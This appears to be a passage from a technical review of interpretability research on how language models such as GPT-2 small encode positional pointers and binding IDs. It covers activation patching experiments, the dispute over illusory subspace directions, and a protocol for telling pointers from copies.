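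Nanda ran the experiment in an afternoon and lists its weaknesses in the post. He did not balance the absolute positions across the seven words, so the probe could partly rely on them. It could also use whether a word's last token begins with a space. A word whose last token begins with a space has only one token, and at a fixed position in the text this makes it more likely that several short words came before it. Nanda also did not record the probe's accuracy or show that the model uses the directions the probe found. The result makes a word-level code plausible in GPT-2 small, but it doesn't show that the S-Inhibition Heads use one.

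### Before or after "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) give the most specific answer so far in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They conclude that the signal indicates whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to approximate another model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and interpret them by looking at the texts in which they are active. The approximation always leaves an error term, the part of the vector that the dictionary can't reproduce.

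Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each attention layer of GPT-2 small, then looked at layer 5, which contains Induction Head 5.5. Hundreds of features were active at least once at the second occurrence of the repeated name. The researchers set each feature to zero in turn and found three that reduced the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Path patching from the features into the S-Inhibition Heads' values identified the same three.

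All three features are active on tokens that have already occurred in the text. Two matter most for BABA sentences and seem to respond when the earlier occurrence came before "and". The third matters for ABBA sentences and responds when the earlier occurrence came after "and". Kissane and colleagues found similar features in layer 3, which contains a Duplicate Token Head, and in layer 6, which contains the other main Induction Head.

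Interpreting features by looking at examples is partly a matter of judgement, so the researchers also tested the idea without the autoencoders. They ran the model on altered sentences, took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the repeated name, and inserted them into the original run. Results are scaled so that 0% is the logit difference with these outputs set to zero and 100% is the original logit difference.

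The first test replaced the names with random ones, added text at the beginning to change the absolute positions, and added filler text to change the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The order of the names relative to "and" stayed the same. The model kept 93% of the logit difference. The second test changed only the word "and", to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

The first test is strong evidence that the distance code Wang and colleagues expected is not the main part of the signal. It is also consistent with their finding that the name hardly matters at this stage. The second test is evidence against a pure order code such as "the second name in the sentence", because replacing "and" with "alongside" leaves the order of the names unchanged.

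Other replacements for "and" had similar effects, with some variation.

| Word in place of "and" | Share of the logit difference that remained |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 44% |
| a comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

Kissane and colleagues go further and propose that the position relative to "and" alone determines the signal, but their data don't quite support this. "Plus" preserves more than twice as much of the logit difference as "including", which is hard to explain if nothing else mattered. The model may treat "plus" as a weaker version of "and". The feature in layer 3 also responds to "or", and several of the examples that activate it most contain "&" or a slash. A more cautious description is that the signal depends on which side of a joining word the name was on, and that "and" is the joining word GPT-2 small recognises best in these sentences.

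Part of the 43% may come from information unrelated to the place, because setting the outputs of two attention layers to zero removes everything these layers write, including the information that a name has occurred twice. The result also doesn't show how well GPT-2 small completes a sentence that contains "alongside", because the activations from the "alongside" sentences went into a run on the original sentence.

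### One address for both orders

Kissane and colleagues also studied how the Name Mover Heads use this code, following one path from attention layer 5 through S-Inhibition Head 8.6 to the queries of Name Mover Head 9.9. They examined the attention score between the final "to" and the second of the two names, and used sparse autoencoders on both the query and key sides to break the score down into pairs of features, one from each side.

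On the query side, they found features for a repeated name that had earlier come before or after "and". On the key side, two features accounted for most of the effect, and both seem to activate on names that follow "and". In the toy model's terms, "follows 'and'" is the address beside the second name, and the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads either matches or opposes it.

In ABBA sentences ("Mary and John", then "John"), the repeated name follows "and". The pairs of features lower attention to that position, so the Name Mover Head attends less to "John", as Wang and colleagues described. In BABA sentences ("John and Mary", then "John"), the receiver follows "and". The same kind of pair raises attention to that position, so the signal directs the head to "Mary", and the head copies the name there.

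If this is right, GPT-2 small can handle both orders with a single address by changing only the sign of the match. Kissane and colleagues describe the S-Inhibition Heads as partly boosting the right name in BABA sentences. The position signal would then point to a position to avoid in one version of the template and to a position to attend to in the other.

The evidence for this is thinner than for the role of "and". Eight pairs of features explain 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 sentences, while pairs involving an error term explain about 15%. The analysis covers only one of the four S-Inhibition Heads and one of the three Name Mover Heads, and it describes the contributions to a score without changing them to test their effects. The researchers also couldn't follow the whole circuit in features, because their autoencoders for layers 7 and 8, where the S-Inhibition Heads are,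 reproduced the activations too poorly.

The finding changes what "position" means in this circuit. Wang and colleagues wrote of the position of the first "John", which suggests a number that the model reads from its position embeddings. A code for which side of "and" a name is on instead gives the name's place relative to another word. This code is still a pointer, because it changes when the names trade places, stays the same when other names take those places, and acts through attention. But it can only distinguish places on opposite sides of "and". In a list of three names, "after 'and'" would identify the last name, but the code could not distinguish the first two.

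### How much of the model carries the signal

Kissane and colleagues studied what the signal means. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, asked how many directions in the residual stream heads use to communicate on the same task. They combined each head's query and key matrices into one matrix and split it into 64 terms with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each term pairs one direction at the attending token with one direction at the attended token:

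score = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

Here u_k and v_k are the two directions, and σ_k is the strength of the term. The vectors have one extra entry that absorbs the constant terms in GPT-2's queries and keys. For each score, Franco and Crovella treated the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less as noise and discarded it. This usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. They could then look for earlier heads that write along those directions, using a single run of the model and no counterfactual input. The heads they found generally included those already known to work together on this task.

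A narrow channel is consistent with a position signal that only has to distinguish two positions, but a few directions could also identify a name. The method shows which heads communicate and through which directions. Determining what those directions represent still requires experiments that vary the name and the position separately.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many heads it takes to change the model's answer. It used pairs of sentences that differ only in which name repeats. For example, one sentence mentions "Mary and John" and then "John", and the other mentions "Mary and John" and then "Mary". It then replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those heads' outputs from the other sentence and counted how often the model switched to the other answer.

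In GPT-2 small, three heads were enough to switch the answer in more than 90% of 2,048 pairs. No single head or combination of two heads among all 144 reached that level.

He and colleagues ran the same test on five other models that had GPT-2 small's architecture and differed from one another only in their random seed. All five chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time, but each needed only two heads to switch the answer, and only one pair worked in each model. The number of heads that carry the answer therefore varies between models that do the task equally well.

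Their sentence pairs can't show whether those two heads send a pointer. Changing which name repeats inverts both the position signal and the token signal, as in the case where Wang and colleagues measured −3.16. To separate the two signals in the other five models, an experimenter would also need source sentences with unrelated names, like those about Anna and Paul.

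## Experiments that tell a pointer from a copy

Many patching experiments have the same flaw as He and colleagues' sentence pairs, which change a name and its place together. Suppose a model reads that the red box holds a key, the blue box a coin and the green box a stamp, and is then asked what is in the red box. The simplest counterfactual input keeps the same list but replaces red with green in the question. Patching the final token's residual stream vector from that run into the original run changes the answer from "key" to "stamp".

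The patch shows that the vector matters, but not what it contains. The output would be "stamp" whether the vector held the word "stamp", a pointer to the third place, or only the request for the green box, which a later head would still have to look up.

### One answer for each hypothesis

With a better counterfactual input, each hypothesis predicts a different answer. Here, the boxes contain new objects and the colours appear in a different order.

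| | First place | Second place | Third place | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | red: key | blue: coin | green: stamp | red | key |
| Counterfactual input | green: ring | red: pen | blue: nail | blue | nail |

The experimenter again patches the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run.

| Answer after the patch | What the patched vector supplied |
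|---|---|
| key | nothing that affected the answer |
| nail | a copy of the counterfactual answer |
| stamp | a pointer to the third place, where the original text has the stamp |
| coin | the request for the blue box, which a later head looked up in the original text |

None of these accounts predicts "ring" or "pen", so either answer would suggest another explanation. In this pair the third place is also the last, so a full experiment needs many pairs with the target in different places. It should also record the logits of all the candidate words, because a weak pointer can raise the logit of "stamp" without making it the top answer.

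The result also depends on the layer. Once a head has fetched the object, the final token's vector contains the answer, whichever mechanism found it. A patch at a late layer therefore gives "nail" in a pointing model too. The pointing model differs at an earlier stage, where the same patch gives "stamp". An experimenter who patches only one layer can easily miss that stage.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) builds its pairs on this principle. In one original input, Ann is paired with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the counterfactual input, Joe is paired with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. After the patch, a pointer to the second place gives "jam", while a request about Ann gives "ale".

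The answer "pie" is still ambiguous, because the word occurs in both texts. The vector could contain either the finished answer or a code for "pie" that a later head uses to find the word in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this code a reflexive pointer. Under the four conditions for a pointer, however, it is a copy used as a search term, because it changes with the item, not with the item's place in the text.

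To separate the two, they changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", which doesn't appear in the original text. A search for "cod" would then find nothing, while a finished answer would still come out as "cod". When they patched the last layer before retrieval in gemma-2-2b-it, a small model, the model did not answer "cod". It might have suppressed words missing from the text, so they repeated the patch one layer later, and the model answered "cod". This rules out suppression anywhere except within that one layer. The boxes example has the same safeguard, since "nail" doesn't appear in the original text.

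### Patching queries, keys and values separately

Once an experimenter has found the head that fetches the object, they can patch its queries, keys and values separately to see how it finds the right place. The table gives the predicted answers for the boxes example, assuming the two texts line up token by token.

| Patched from the counterfactual run | The head follows a pointer to a place | The head searches for a colour |
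|---|---|---|
| Queries | stamp | coin |
| Keys | key | coin |
| Values | ring | ring |
| Queries and keys | stamp | stamp |
| Keys and values | ring | pen |

Patching only the keys is especially useful because it shows whether the head in the original run has a pointer to the first place or is searching for "red". The counterfactual keys have the same place codes in the same order, so a pointer still leads to the first place, where the original value is "key". A search for "red" now leads to the second place, where the original value is "coin". Patching only the values changes the payload in either case, so it confirms that the head fetches something but not how it finds it. Patching queries and keys together also fails to distinguish the two.

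Path patching can run such tests on a single connection between two heads. Wang and colleagues first record all activations on the original and counterfactual inputs. They then rerun the original input, replacing the sending head's output with its counterfactual value and freezing every other head's output at its original value. From this run they save the receiving head's new query, key or value. Finally, they run the original input again, insert only that saved vector, and let the model recompute everything that depends on it. Because the MLPs between the two heads aren't frozen, the measured connection may include some of their processing.

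In the names task, "Interpretability in the Wild" concentrated on the Name Mover Heads' queries. This makes sense because the attention mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. "Mary" and the first "John" come before the repetition, so their keys can't contain information about which name will repeat. The paper also found no significant direct effect through the S-Inhibition Heads' queries.

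In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found in Llama-7B the same route known from the names task, first through values and then through queries. The model read a list of seven boxes and their contents, then had to name the object in one of them. One group of heads worked at the box label in the question. A second group carried the first group's output through its values to the final token, where it entered the queries of a third group, which attended to the right object.

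This route is typical of a pointer, but the token signal in GPT-2 small also takes it. Only a well-chosen counterfactual input can therefore show whether the vector encodes a position.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency

Patching can run in either direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes noising, which inserts an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one. If performance drops, the component is necessary. The reverse patch, usually called denoising, inserts the clean activation into the corrupted run, and the component is sufficient if performance recovers.

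The usual score for the reverse patch is misleading for pointers. Suppose the experimenter inserts the original signal into the counterfactual run of the boxes example. If the signal is a pointer to the first place, the model answers "ring", the object there in that run. If it is a copy, the model answers "key", and if it is a request for the red box, the model answers "pen". An experimenter who only checks whether "key" returns would conclude that a working pointer had failed. A pointer is enough to select a place but can't restore the object that used to be there, so the experiment has to score the answer against the object at that place in the receiving run.

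The test of necessity has a weakness too, because backup heads can hide the loss of a component. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their whole circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. The two matched when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a targeted search found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two logit differences, or 87% of the original value, which shows that the circuit leaves out heads the model can use.

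Showing that a whole circuit is sufficient also gives little evidence about what its heads send. Prakash and colleagues kept 72 heads in Llama-7B and replaced the output of all others with means. Accuracy stayed at 66%, the same as for the full model, while random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero. This is strong evidence that they had found the right heads, but they needed a separate experiment to find out whether those heads passed on an object, a label or a position.

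### Learned masks and directions

Testing every head separately is slow and misses heads that only have an effect together. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) introduced a method that searches for sets of components. The experimenter writes a list of requirements, or desiderata, each with an original input, a counterfactual input and the answer the patched model should give. Every component gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines whether the patch includes it. Gradient descent adjusts these weights to make the patched model give the target answers as often as possible.

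Prakash and colleagues applied this to the heads they had found. In their example, the original input has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. The counterfactual inputs all have a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, but their questions differ.

| Information sought | Box in the counterfactual question | Target answer after the patch |
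|---|---|---|
| The object | B | cup |
| The box label | Y | pot |
| The position | C | cross |

The question about Box C distinguishes a pointer from a copy. A copied object would lead to the answer "computer", while a pointer to the third position would lead to "cross", the third object in the original text. The label C would lead to neither, because it has no match in that text. The search selected 71% and 70% of the heads in the two groups that pass information towards the final fetching heads. All the fetching heads encoded the object. The researchers then confirmed these roles on 500 new examples, repeating the test ten times with different samples.

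A mask selects whole heads, which is too coarse when one head sends two signals, as the S-Inhibition Heads do. Distributed alignment search looks for a narrower target, a direction or small set of directions within an activation. For a single direction v of length one, the patch is

h_patched = h_original + (v · h_counterfactual − v · h_original) v

so it replaces only the amount of the activation that lies along v. Gradient descent chooses v so that the patched model behaves as if one property of the input, such as the order of the names, had changed.

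Researchers often score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. A high score shows that v can control the answer, but it doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses v to carry that information.

### The dispute over illusory directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a learned direction can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. Only the third value carries x to the output. The first also varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

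Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch fully succeeds even though it doesn't change the third value, which normally carries the number. It uses the difference in the first value to activate the second, which is otherwise inactive.

They found the same effect with name position in GPT-2 small. Their inputs differed only in the order of the first two names, as in "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John". In both, "John" repeats and the right answer is "Mary". A copied answer or name therefore changes nothing, but a reversed position signal makes the model answer "John".

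The researchers searched for a direction in two places at the final token: the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer. Both lie between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP.

| What the patch replaced | Average reduction in logit difference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
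| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that the Name Mover Heads' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If the logit difference falls by 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and if it falls further, the wrong name has the higher logit on average. Replacing the MLP activation only along the direction removed almost half the logit difference, but replacing the entire activation slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output also eliminated most of the direction's effect. These results match the pattern in the small network.

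The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Mover Heads' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This comparison matters because a pointer has to act by changing attention.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a genuine representation will often include such directions. In their view, the effects are facts about how networks represent information, and interpretability methods should be able to find them.

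Wu and colleagues supported this with the same small network. Makelov and colleagues regard the third hidden value, with direction (0, 0, 1), as the genuine carrier. The part of this direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along that part, again from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8, so by this test the genuine direction would also count as an illusion.

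The result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Scaled to length one, it gives an output of exactly 5, and the counterexample disappears. The test still doesn't work in the small network, because the illusory direction also passes after the same correction. The output there depends on a single direction, so both patches reduce to the same patch. The small network is therefore useful for understanding how the effect arises, but not for checking whether the test detects it. The GPT-2 result doesn't have this problem, because that MLP can write in hundreds of directions.

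Wu and colleagues also objected to how Makelov and colleagues measured success. Wu and colleagues read a change in 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, whatever happened to the logit difference. A model that lowers its probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 loses about half the logit difference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues reply in their paper that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one component that removes half the difference is important. Both points are fair, and reporting both the share of changed answers and the logit difference avoids the problem.

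In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may not work for any other fact. This objection doesn't apply to the name-position experiment, which tested its direction on new names, objects, places and templates.

The two groups agree on the main measurements. In their own search, Wu and colleagues reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also found that no single head in layer 8 was enough. Leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10 reduced accuracy most, but those two together reached less than 20%. Testing heads only one at a time would therefore miss the signal.

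Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is the best evidence for caution. Training can't have put name position into random weights, so a successful patch in an MLP is weak evidence that the MLP carries name position. They acknowledge that an MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, but consider this less likely. They advise searching in the residual stream, which every update at a token has to pass through, and checking how later components read the direction.

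A failed search is weak evidence as well. Wu and colleagues found almost no name-position information at earlier tokens, even though Wang and colleagues traced its source to the second "John". One of Wu and colleagues' searches covered all 16 earlier tokens together at layer 7. If the patch comes after that layer's attention heads, S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9 have already moved their share of the information to the final token. The search also looked for only one direction, so it could have missed a more complicated code.

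### What an average leaves in place

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the averaged texts. The choice of texts is particularly important for pointers because experimenters often use a fixed template, which varies the names but keeps their positions the same.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in an early version of their study. They took means over the task's own sentences, and removing the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads seemed to do little harm. Each of those sentences repeats a name, so the mean still contained that information. They switched to sentences with three unrelated names but still averaged within each template to preserve grammatical information.

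The mean can also preserve the location. Suppose a head's output at the second "John" is the sum of three parts:

output = r + s d + n

Here r indicates that a name has been repeated, and n depends on which name it is. The direction d encodes the repeated name's position, with s equal to 1 if that name came second in the opening pair and −1 if it came first. Within the ABBA version of a template, the individual names average out but s is always 1, so the mean contains r + d and keeps the position signal. With equal numbers of ABBA and BABA sentences, the two values of s cancel and the mean keeps only r.

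| Information at the second "John" | Mean over one name order | Mean over both orders equally | Mean over sentences with three unrelated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which name is repeated | removed | removed | removed |
| That a name is repeated | kept | kept | removed |
| Whether it came first or second | kept | removed | removed |
| Where names stand in the template | kept | kept | kept |

The middle column holds only if the codes for the two places are exact opposites. If each place has its own code, as in the toy model with three cells, the mean is a weaker pointer to several places at once. In that model, head B multiplies the pointer by 10 to get its query. If half the texts mark cell 1 and half mark cell 2, the averaged pointer gives scores of 5, 5 and 0. Head B then splits nearly all its attention equally between the first two cells.

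The problem is worse with an uneven set of texts. If three-quarters mark cell 1 and the rest mark cell 2, the scores are 7.5, 2.5 and 0, and softmax gives cell 1 a weight of 0.993, so the averaged signal points almost entirely to cell 1. With head A's output replaced by this average, the model would still get about three-quarters of the texts right, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that head A hardly matters.

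Sentences with three unrelated names avoid this, but they remove both the repetition and the position of the repeated name. A drop in performance then shows that the heads matter, but not which information the model needed. To test position alone, the replacement should come from a sentence that also repeats a name but has the opening names swapped.

### A protocol

1. List the signals that could explain the behaviour, including at least a copied answer, a pointer to a place and a transferred request. Write down the answer that each predicts after a patch.

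2. Build pairs of inputs in which all these answers differ from one another and from the original answer. Keep the texts aligned token by token, and make sure the counterfactual answer doesn't occur in the original text. Vary the target's place across pairs.

3. Patch the whole residual stream vector at the final token, one layer at a time, and record how often each candidate answer comes out on top and how its logit changes. Look for a stage at which the answer follows the place, before the layer at which the patch transfers the finished answer. If there is none, repeat the patch at earlier tokens, such as the label in the question.

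4. Find the heads that fetch the answer and patch their queries, keys and values separately. Then trace the signal back to the heads that send it, and test sets of heads as well as single ones.

5. Change the item at the target place after the sending head has run and before the fetching head reads it. If the signal is a pointer, the model's answer should change to the new item.

6. Patch in both directions. Score the reverse patch by the item at the indicated place in the receiving run, and check for backup heads before calling any component unnecessary.

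7. If a learned direction or mask supports the claim, test it on names, objects and templates that played no part in training. Compare a learned direction with a patch of the whole component and with a patch that leaves out the parts later components can't read. Confirm that it changes the fetching head's attention.

8. Before ablating a head, check what is constant across the texts that supply the mean. If the target's place is constant or much more common than the others, choose different texts, or insert the head's output from one text with a different target place.

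## What a pointer encodes, and when the code fails

An experiment that follows this protocol can show that a signal points to a position, but not how the signal encodes that position. In GPT-2 small, a pointer that encodes a distance in tokens and one that encodes "after 'and'" lead to the same name in ordinary sentences, but can lead to different names when the text changes. The encoding therefore determines which texts make a pointer lead to the wrong item.

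### Four ways to identify a place

Suppose a text states that coffee is in Box Z, a stone is in Box M and a map is in Box H, in that order, and ends with the question "What is in Box M?" A model could locate "stone" by its token position, by its distance from the question or by its order among the objects, as the second one mentioned. It could also attach the same arbitrary label to both "stone" and "Box M".

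Let "stone" be token 10, and let the model answer at token 30. Three changes to the text separate the first three codes.

| Change to the text | Token position | Distance | Order of mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | second |
| Five tokens of filler before the list | 15 | 20 | second |
| Five tokens of filler between the list and the question | 10 | 25 | second |
| A new pair of eight tokens at the start of the list | 18 | 20 | third |

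The prefix test in GPT-2 added text only before the list, as in the second row.

A shared label can have any value as long as it matches in both places, so changing the text doesn't reveal the label. An experimenter has to change it inside the model. Changing the label only at "stone" should break the link to Box M, and making the same change at "Box M" should restore the link.

### Labels shared by a name and its attribute

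Feng and Steinhardt ran this test in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), mostly on Meta's LLaMA 30B. A typical text says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and asks which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model gives each pair a binding ID. "Alice" and "France" get ID 0, while "Bob" and "Thailand" get ID 1. To answer, the model retrieves the country that has the same ID as Bob.

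In their account, the model simply adds the ID to the content. If f stands for the content and b for the ID, the vectors at the k-th name and the k-th country are

name vector = f(name) + b_name(k),  country vector = f(country) + b_country(k)

A later part of the model has to be able to match the two ID vectors as a pair, but they don't have to be equal. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the difference between ID 1 and ID 0, subtracting the average vector at the first country from the average vector at the second. The content averages out, so the difference mostly contains whatever distinguishes the two positions. They then added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which swaps the IDs but leaves the words where they are. They did the same for the names.

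| IDs swapped | Accuracy, question about the first name | Accuracy, question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy here is agreement with the original text, so a value near zero means the model linked each person to the other country. The last row is the best evidence for a shared label, because the second swap cancels the first. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

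Later reasoning steps also use the swapped labels. In one variant, LLaMA 65B had to work out which city a person lived in and then look up which colour the resident of that city liked. Swapping the labels of the countries reduced accuracy on the two names from 0.73 and 0.79 to 0.25 and 0.28, and swapping both sets of labels restored it to 0.71 and 0.77.

A separate experiment tested whether the model matches names to countries by token position. Models with rotary embeddings apply position only when a head computes attention, so an experimenter can change a stored vector's apparent position. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two names' vectors, and the answers hardly changed. When they did the same with the countries, the country that appeared later became slightly more likely, whichever person the question was about. They reasonably treat this as a general bias towards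 recent items. If the model had matched pairs by token position or distance, its answers should have switched.

The IDs also work across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt removed the IDs from the task about capitals and inserted IDs estimated elsewhere. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, since the text contains three pairs.

| Source of the IDs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| A version that lists all the names before all the countries | 0.87 |
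| People and the food they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The second row shows that the labels don't depend on a name and its country being in the same sentence.

This evidence supports a label that doesn't depend on content, but the label may encode order rather than being arbitrary. The estimated difference comes from comparing second countries with first countries, so it would look the same if the label meant "second". Moving finished vectors can't rule this out, because an order code inside a vector moves with it. Swapping whole vectors in the toy pointing model left the same ambiguity.

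Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where the model copies information instead of using a pointer. Tulu 13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, classified film reviews using options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". The researchers took the vectors at the end of each option word from a text with the two letters swapped. Inserting these vectors almost completely switched the model's answers. The option words and their order were the same in both texts, so a binding ID would have been the same too. The vector at "Negative" must therefore have contained the letter itself.

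### Order of mention along one direction

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that binding depends largely on an ordering ID, an internal code for whether an item was the first, second or third of its kind. They used 1,000 lists of seven objects in seven boxes, each followed by a question about one box, and recorded the vector at the box's letter in the question. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It showed that the vectors in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B are arranged in order of the box's place in the list.

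To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues took questions about the first box and shifted that box's vector along the direction in equal steps. One list of objects was coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, so the right answer was "coffee".

| Steps | Object at that place | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
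| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The miss at step 3 fits their explanation that each place covers a range on a continuous line, so one step may stay within a range or skip the next. Across all the lists, each object's logit peaked at roughly the number of steps matching its place.

Dai and colleagues changed the text in two ways to separate order from token position. First, they put filler of different lengths before the list. The filler's length had almost no correlation with the values along the direction, while the correlation with order stayed high. Second, they repeated a fixed phrase such as "the PC is in Box Z" before some items, which moved those items to later tokens without adding new boxes. Boxes with different places in the order could then share a token position, but the vectors still lined up by order.

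Binding and order coincide whenever each box holds one object. To separate them, the researchers wrote texts that mention the same objects and boxes in the same order but never say that any object is in a box. The values for objects and boxes along the direction were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. In other lists, where several objects shared a box, an object and its own box tended to be closer along the direction than an arbitrary pair. The direction therefore mainly carries order, possibly with some information about binding, so the binding IDs in short lists are likely to be mostly ordering IDs.

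The study measures the code for boxes and objects only in the questions. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't show how the model assigns the code in the list or which heads read it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces ordering IDs through more of the computation.

### The Nth answer in a multiple-choice question

An order code would be useful for answering multiple-choice questions. Each letter comes before its answer text, so the attention mask keeps the vector at "B" from containing anything about the answer that follows. Once the model has found the right text, it still has to identify the matching letter.

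*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this step in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind model, using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7B version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

In the larger model, some heads at the last token attend to the text of the right answer. Their output enters the queries of other heads, called correct letter heads, which attend to the letter in front of that answer and copy it to the output.

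Lieberum and colleagues examined what the queries contain by taking the queries and keys from 1,024 prompts, subtracting the averages and finding the directions with the most variation. Three dimensions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation, and restricting the heads to those three did not reduce the heads' effect. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and each query lay in roughly the same direction as the key for the right letter. Three is an unsurprising number, because the centres of four clusters span at most three dimensions once the average is subtracted.

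The prompts differed in length, so a fixed token position can't explain why queries from one prompt work in another. But as long as the labels are A to D, a code for "Nth answer" and a code for the letter would give the same results. To tell these apart, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts.

| Change | Result with the three dimensions found on A–D |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between the answers instead of line breaks | little change |
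| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | they recovered a third to half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The test with numbers is hard to interpret because Chinchilla did badly on these prompts even without an intervention. The test with random letters is more informative, because a code for order should have worked with any letters, while a code for the letters A to D should have failed. The heads appear to use a mixture of the two. The signal only partly meets the second of the four conditions for a pointer, because it changes somewhat with the item at the place.

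With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the right directions but were shorter. Shorter vectors can make attention less selective. For example, suppose the code's four directions form a regular tetrahedron, and the code adds 6 to the attention score of the right letter. It then adds −2 to each of the other three, and softmax gives the right letter a weight of 0.999. If both the query and the key shrink to half their length, the contributions become 1.5 and −0.5, and the right letter's weight falls to 0.71, leaving 0.29 for the other three.

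### When a list outgrows the code

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, investigated why GPT-2 small gets worse at recalling items as a list grows. They began with the weights that connect the S-Inhibition Heads to Name Mover Head 9.9. A composition score measures how well the directions that one matrix writes match those that another reads:

score = ‖W_1 W_2‖ / (‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖)

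Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score was nearly useless for whole heads, because head pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used a singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into 64 terms, each writing along a single direction. One term of S-Inhibition Head 8.6 then scored five standard deviations above the head's average. The other S-Inhibition Heads also had one or two dominant terms each.

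A term that writes along a single direction can pass on only one number, the amount it writes. In the names task, one number is enough. Replacing the output of head 8.10 with a large negative multiple of its dominant direction made the Name Mover Head avoid the first name, and a large positive multiple made it avoid the second. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained no name from the text, which is strong evidence that the head passes a pointer. Patching such directions between sentences reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and changed 35% of the answers.

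In a longer list, the model must choose among more than two positions. One example from the research begins "I will buy a plate, a pear, a pen, and a textbook" and continues "First, I will get the plate, the pen, the pear, and then the". The model has to name the remaining item. It tends to choose the last item in the first list whether or not that is right, and it does so more often in longer lists.

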